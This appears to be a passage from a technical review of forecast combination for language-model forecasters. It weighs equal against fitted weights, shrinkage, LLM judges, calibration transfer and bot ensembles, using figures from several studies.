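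Qian and colleagues add that comparisons are often biased toward the plain average. Researchers tend to screen out bad forecasters beforehand, and those that remain deserve roughly equal weights. Publication bias may also play a part, since people tend not to write about the plain average when it does badly.

An average of forecasts can be less accurate than the best forecast alone. Suppose one forecaster uses the right model and another always predicts the long-run mean. If half of the variation in the outcome is predictable, the average of their forecasts has 25% more squared error than the first forecaster's alone. The goal in that case is to find the best forecaster, but when forecasters have separate evidence, the goal is to find a combination that beats all of them.

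According to results that Qian and colleagues cite from Yang (2004), with a long record, the unavoidable extra error from finding the best weights grows almost in proportion to the number of forecasters. The extra error from matching the best single forecaster grows only with the logarithm of that number. No fitting method removes this difference. Qian and colleagues propose including the plain average as one of the candidates, so that a system can fall back on it when the fitted weights do badly.

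In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that fitted weights often beat equal weights but that the usual tests are too weak to show it. In their simulations, the best weight for one forecaster was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, a test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half of the time. They trace this weakness to the usual practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. When they fit everything in one step, the puzzle disappears, including in an example with daily returns on American shares.

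Their criticism of the tests is convincing, so people should be careful about citing the puzzle as proof that weights are useless. Most users of language models can't apply their remedy, because they can't retrain GPT or Claude along with the weights. Weak tests also make it hard to prove that weights help. If tests on 1,000 observations often can't detect that a weight of 0.25 beats one of 0.5, a developer with 200 resolved questions can't show that a fitted combination works.

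### What longer records and shrinkage can fix

The best objection to this argument is that it describes bad practice. The error added by fitting falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the track record, so it becomes negligible when the record is long enough. A developer with a short record can shrink the weights.

Shrinkage means moving only part of the way from a default, such as equal weights, to the fitted weights. Let G be the gain that the ideal weights would bring over the default, C the cost of fitting, and s the share of the move that the developer makes. The expected shortfall from the ideal weights is then

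s² × C + (1 − s)² × G.

The first part is the noise that remains after shrinkage, and the second is the gain lost by shrinking. Their sum is lowest at s = G / (G + C), where the combination beats the default by G² / (G + C). That is always above zero, so the right amount of shrinkage never does worse than the default on average. For the five forecasters and nine question types, with G = 0.0025, the results are as follows.

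| Resolved questions | Cost of fitting | Fitted weights against a plain average | Best share to keep | Shrunk weights against a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0135 | 0.0110 worse | 16% | 0.0004 better |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0002 worse | 48% | 0.0012 better |
| 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 better | 82% | 0.0021 better |

The objection's arithmetic is correct. Shrinkage can prevent overfitting on a short track record, turning a serious loss at 200 questions into a tiny gain. At 5,000 questions it makes little difference.

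The best share is hard to choose because it depends on G, which is unknown in advance and hard to estimate from a short record. The gate that Tiwari and colleagues built uses a fixed rule, n / (n + 50) for a source with n resolved questions. The best rule in the example has the same form, but with 120 in place of 50. At 22 questions per source, a constant of 50 would keep 31% instead of 16%, and the gain over the plain average would vanish. Too much shrinkage is safer than too little, because it can only reduce the gain, while too little can cause a loss.

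Long records do exist: Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 test questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Such an archive is good for learning how market prices go wrong, since the prices date from before the outcomes. It is much less useful for learning how far to trust a new language model, whose training data may cover most of those outcomes.

Some evidence for learned weights comes from records of moderate length. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for pairs of language models on ForecastBench, in 16 groups that each had more than 1,000 shared subquestions. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model, and adding more models did not consistently help. This fits the rule that each weight must improve the forecast by more than the estimation error it adds, since fitting two weights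 adds little error on a record of that length.

It also leaves the earlier problems in place. The study covered 1,121 pairs, about 70 per group, so a winning pair may not have been identifiable beforehand. Many of ForecastBench's subquestions also share events. For example, one may ask whether it will rain in both of two cities and another whether it will rain in only the first, so 1,000 subquestions provide less information than 1,000 separate questions. The n in the cost rule's 1/n term is the number of separate questions, and the term has no effect on leaks or on weights fitted to last year's model.

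## What trained combinations have achieved

By the rule that each number fitted to n resolved questions adds about σ²/n to the Brier score, a plain average should be hard to beat with a few hundred questions, and learned weights should start to help with a few thousand. Published results mostly fit this pattern. They also show that many corrections fail because the new questions or the new forecasting system differ from the old ones, which the rule doesn't cover.

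### Averages and judges

The simplest combinations have no fitted parameters. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues scored 0.1182 with one run per question and 0.1140 with the average of ten. The median of the ten scored 0.1138 and the average without the highest and lowest runs scored 0.1142, so the choice among the three hardly matters. On MarketLiquid, their harder set of prediction-market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs, and going up to fifteen added little. Random variation between runs would produce this pattern, because averaging five runs removes 80% of the variance and averaging fifteen removes 93%.

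An LLM judge has to beat the average to be worth using. In a separate comparison, Alur and colleagues scored their three designs on the same 498 questions.

| Design | Brier score | Questions on which it beat all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searches to settle disagreements, then revises | 0.1125 | 3.8% |
| Merges the forecasts without searching | 0.1168 | 0.6% |
| Picks one of the ten | 0.1191 | 0% |
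| No judge, one run | 0.1199 | |

Only the judge that could search did better than the plain average, which scored 0.1140. The other two judges had the same ten forecasts and did worse than simply averaging them.

The searching judge's lead of 0.0015 is small. Both comparisons include a score for a single run on the same questions, and the two scores should match but are 0.1182 and 0.1199. That gap of 0.0017 is larger than the judge's lead, and it probably comes from chance in which runs the system produced or picked. Averages of ten runs vary less than single runs, so the lead may be real, but 498 questions are too few to tell.

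It is also unclear how much the judge adds after the system's final correction. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 for the finished system, which includes the judge, and the same score in a comparison of corrections that starts from the plain average.

Yuan and colleagues provide a stronger test with a judge trained to reconcile related forecasts, because they separated the training and test questions by date. They trained the judge on questions that resolved before March 2026, chose among saved versions using questions released in March and April, and tested it on 1,587 questions released between 10 May and 5 July. Training penalised the judge for moving away from the original forecast, which has the same effect as shrinking weights towards a default.

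Three training runs with different random seeds improved the Brier score by 8.7%, 9.6% and 9.8%. The average gain was larger on questions from prediction markets (11.1%) than on questions from data series (7.7%). GPT-5.1, given nearly the same prompt but no training, improved the score by only 5.8%, so an untrained judge again did slightly worse than averaging ten runs (6.6%). The trained judge did better than averaging, but the difference could be due to chance.

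Yuan and colleagues also trained a version that saw ten runs of the same question instead of related questions, and its gain was almost the same, at 8.9%. The judge seems to benefit from reading more research, whether it was done for related questions or for the same one.

### Corrections that travel badly

The Bridgewater system's slope of √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), who studied how to combine several experts' forecasts. Alur and colleagues compared this constant with corrections fitted to data. In one test they fitted each correction to the 498 questions themselves, leaving out the one they were scoring. In the other they fitted it to an older set that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024. Without any correction, the score was 0.1140.

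| Correction | Constant set in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The constant improved the score by 0.0064. Fitting the correction to the benchmark gained another 0.0005, about what the rule gives for fitting two numbers (2 × 0.107 / 498 ≈ 0.0004). Fitting it to the older questions instead lost almost half of the constant's gain. Isotonic regression, which is far more flexible, lost almost all of its gain when it was fitted to one set and applied to the other.

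The same constant worsened GPT-5.1's score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 when Yuan and colleagues applied it to their 2026 questions, so the case for fixed constants is weaker than it looks. The correction also made the forecasts less consistent, with a 28% increase in violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%.

If the score is roughly a parabola in the slope, raising the slope from 1 to 1.73 helps only when the best slope is above the midpoint, about 1.37. The best slope for GPT-5.1's forecasts was therefore probably below 1.37, whereas the best slope for the Bridgewater system was 2.27. A constant slope may therefore be wrong for a different system, even though it can't overfit.

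On the GPT-5.1 questions, the borrowed slope scored at least 0.0025 worse than the best slope. A slope fitted to n independent questions from the same system scores about 0.15 / n worse than the best, which is less than 0.0025 once n exceeds 60. So a short record can justify fitting one number, provided that the record comes from the system in use.

Dai and colleagues tested whether calibrators transfer between question sources. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They then tested it, isotonic regression and their own Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator on later questions from those platforms and on the Kalshi set. The table shows the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B.

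| Forecast | Brier, same platforms | ECE, same platforms | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling improved forecasts on the platforms it was fitted on but worsened them on Kalshi. Overfitting can't explain the decline, because fitting two parameters to 1,917 questions should worsen the Brier score by about 0.00015. On Kalshi it worsened by 0.013, nearly ninety times as much.

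The more likely cause is that the calibrator had learned how often questions on the first two platforms resolve yes. On those platforms the corrected forecasts scored 0.142, about the same as answering 17% every time (0.141), so the correction only brought this model level with a constant forecast. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts contained more information to recover. Platt scaling improved its score from 0.146 to 0.129, well below the constant forecast's.

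Correcting a forecaster that is already well calibrated can worsen its calibration, even on familiar questions. On the same platforms, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Future-as-a-label-32B from 0.046 to 0.061.

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator held up on Kalshi, perhaps because it takes the question as input and can correct a finance question differently from a political one. It also does some of the forecasting itself. On the original platforms, it scored 0.136 when given the forecast from the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.140 when Dai and colleagues withheld that forecast.

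### Weighting a model against a market

Alur and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of their system's forecast and the market price on two sets of questions. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). The fitted weights were 0.87 for the system and 0.13 for the market. On questions left out of the fit, the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system alone.

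Under the rule, fitting one weight should cause a loss of 0.075 / 76 ≈ 0.001, a quarter of the actual loss, so a few unlucky questions probably caused most of it. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00, so 76 questions were too few to estimate it precisely.

On MarketLiquid, the combination gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone and 0.126 for the system alone. MarketLiquid's 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each sampled at five dates. If each market is counted once, fitting the weight worsens the score by about 0.0003, far less than the 0.005 gained over the market alone.

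Tiwari and colleagues' gate has 36 free weights and combines an outside forecast with four open models. The models answered without searching, and the best of them had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecast. Tiwari and colleagues tested several combinations on 4,974 questions in date order, refitting the weights as outcomes became known.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outside forecast after calibration | 0.07573 |
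| One set of weights for all questions | 0.07428 |
| Gate, with weights for each source | 0.07319 |
| Stacker with about 150 parameters | 0.07308 |
| Up to 500 small decision trees | 0.07302 |

The gate improved on the calibrated outside forecast by 3.35%, or 0.0025, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. This gain already accounts for accuracy lost in fitting the weights, because the weights used to forecast each question were fitted without its outcome.

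Separate weights for each source account for 0.0011 of the gain (interval 0.0003 to 0.0019). Tiwari and colleagues had decided beforehand that a gain under 0.001 would be too small to matter in practice, and the interval includes such values, so this part of the result is weaker than the whole.

The differences in performance between the gate and the flexible models at the bottom of the table were small enough to be due to chance. The stacker's penalties on large weights evidently kept its many parameters from worsening its predictions more than slightly.

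Tiwari and colleagues developed the method on the 4,974 questions and kept 1,173 later ones for a separate check. The gate's gain on the later questions was 0.0023, nearly the same. However, the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero, so the check does not confirm the gain. Judging by the width of that interval, it would take about 3,300 questions to detect a true gain of this size four times out of five.

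Most of the benefit came from sources where the outside forecast was based on less information. The gate improved the score by only 0.0004 on the 1,904 Polymarket questions, which could be chance, and by 0.0048 on the 601 questions from INFER, a forecasting crowd. Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the market and crowd questions by how many people or how much money was involved. The language models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

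The 0.03 seems to conflict with the weight of one third that the Bridgewater system received in liquid markets. The obvious difference is that the Bridgewater system could search the news, while the models in the gate answered from memory, so their forecasts contained little that traders in a busy market didn't already know.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested two ways of predicting when a model would beat the outside forecast. A signal built from the record of past performance had an AUROC of 0.681. The models' own stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.463 and 0.501, no better than chance.

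### Pairs of weaker models

In 11 of their 16 groups, Peng and colleagues found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest single model. They fitted a weight for each model in a pair on half of each group's questions, at least 500, and scored the result on the other half.

However, the 11 winning pairs were identified only from their results on the test half. A group of 18 models has 17 weaker ones, which form 136 possible pairs, and the best of 136 will do well partly by luck. Across all groups, only 315 of the 1,121 pairs, or 28%, matched or beat the strongest model, so a pair chosen at random would usually have done worse than that model.

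Peng and colleagues also used the test half to identify the strongest model, so luck improves its score too and makes it harder for the pairs to beat. They were asking whether good pairs exist, and looking back is reasonable for that question. A developer needs to know whether the first half of the record can identify a pair that wins on the second, and the figure of 11 groups doesn't show that.

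The comparison between fitted and equal weights is more useful because it covers every pair. Fitted weights beat both members of the pair in 1,073 of the 1,121 cases, while a plain average did so in 736. This is not very surprising under the overfitting rule. Fitting two weights to 500 questions adds about 0.0006 to the expected error, and the larger groups had almost 1,500 questions for fitting.

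Some of the gain may come from correcting bias. The fitted weights don't have to add up to 1, so weights of 0.4 each turn two 50% forecasts into 40%. Lowering forecasts this way helps if the models lean towards yes. A fitted pool on the log-odds scale leaves two 50% forecasts at 50%, and it matched the strongest model for only 84 pairs. However, Peng and colleagues ran a control and concluded that recalibrating the models individually doesn't generally explain the gains.

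Another weakness is that Peng and colleagues split the subquestions into halves at random instead of by date, so two parts of the same combination question can fall in different halves. They kept such parts together only when they analysed politics and finance separately. In those tests, fitted pairs did especially well in finance, where single models were easier to beat because even the strongest scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the no-skill score of 0.25.

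With three models instead of two, 12 groups had a winning combination, and with four or five the number went back to 11.

Igor Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) provides more favourable evidence for flexible models. According to Peng and colleagues, Douven combined the forecasts of fifteen language models and found that logistic regression and a neural network both beat every individual model and the classical averages. A search for simple formulas that reproduce the learned combinations suggested that disagreement among the models was an important source of the gain. A learned combination can use this disagreement, which a plain average ignores, for example by moving further from 50% when all fifteen models agree.

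The summary doesn't give the number of questions, which strongly affects how much a model overfits. Logistic regression on fifteen forecasts has 16 parameters. At a Brier score of 0.1, overfitting would worsen the score by 0.0032 with 500 training questions and by 0.0003 with 5,000. A neural network usually has many more parameters, so it depends even more on a long record or strong penalties.

### Ten bots out of 274

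A plain average also does badly when most of the forecasters are poor. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 season of FutureEval, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. A team would score roughly −12.08 by giving 62% to events that happened and that the professionals had put at 70%.

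The team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its 274 bots' forecasts, so the team is only as good as its middling bots. Averaging removes errors that differ from bot to bot, but not a mistake that most of them share. Plain averages do well in economics partly because researchers screen out the bad forecasters first.

Screening bots is a kind of fitting. Luck would inflate the ten bots' scores if they qualified on the same questions on which they then faced the professionals, but not if they qualified on other questions. Among 274 equally good bots, the top ten would on average score about 2.2 standard errors above the rest by luck alone. Metaculus reported a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bot team's score in spring 2026, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If a single bot's score is equally uncertain, luck could account for about 4 points of the 12-point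 gap between the two summer teams. Most of the gap would remain, so choosing good bots matters more than having many.

A season is a fairly short record for choosing bots. The spring season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, so a developer who fitted a separate weight for each bot would have fewer than two questions per weight. Picking ten bots and weighting them equally requires estimating much less from that record.

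### Practices that limit overfitting

These results suggest starting by averaging five to ten runs of a good model, which needs no track record. Once about a hundred resolved questions from the same system are available, a developer can also fit a slope. Until then, leaving the forecasts unadjusted is safer than borrowing a constant from another system, unless that system uses the same model, the same kind of search and the same number of runs.

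Weights for several forecasters need a longer record. Tiwari and colleagues don't fit any weights until 150 questions have resolved, and the estimated loss from fitting suggests that this is close to the minimum. At 150 questions, the loss for four free weights is 4 × 0.075 / 150 = 0.002, almost as much as the 0.0025 that their gate eventually gained. Separate weights for each type of question should start at the common weights and move away from them slowly, as results for that type accumulate.

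Date order matters at each stage of fitting, including calibration. The gate's calibrator learns only from forecasts that the gate made before the outcomes were known. If it learned from forecasts on questions used to fit the weights, those forecasts would look more accurate than future ones, and the calibrator would correct future forecasts too little. Tiwari and colleagues also kept questions about the same event from appearing in both their development questions and the later check, and left an eight-week gap between the two.

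The final test set should be large, and nobody should have used it to choose anything, including the prompt, the language model and the number of runs. The developer should use it once. If the test can't show that a gain is real, the simpler system is the safer choice.

Results that look too good also need checking. When Alur and colleagues compared language models on MarketLiquid, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than the market price. But they found that 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions.

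The evidence on judges suggests that their gains come from search. A judge that rereads the same forecasts tends to do worse than their average, and the reasoning behind a forecast helps only if it contains research. When Dai and colleagues gave their calibrator the reasoning of models that had not searched, its Brier score changed by 0.001, improving with one model and worsening with another. Yuan and colleagues' judge depended on reasoning from a model that had searched.

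Results from FutureEval are consistent with this, though they only show a correlation. Metaculus found that bots using more research sources tended to score higher. Winning bots used about 1.7 different sources on average and the others 1.0, and no single search provider had a consistent advantage. In the Bridgewater system, the judge's most useful searches often looked up how frequently similar events had happened, or checked a claim one of the ten agents had made.
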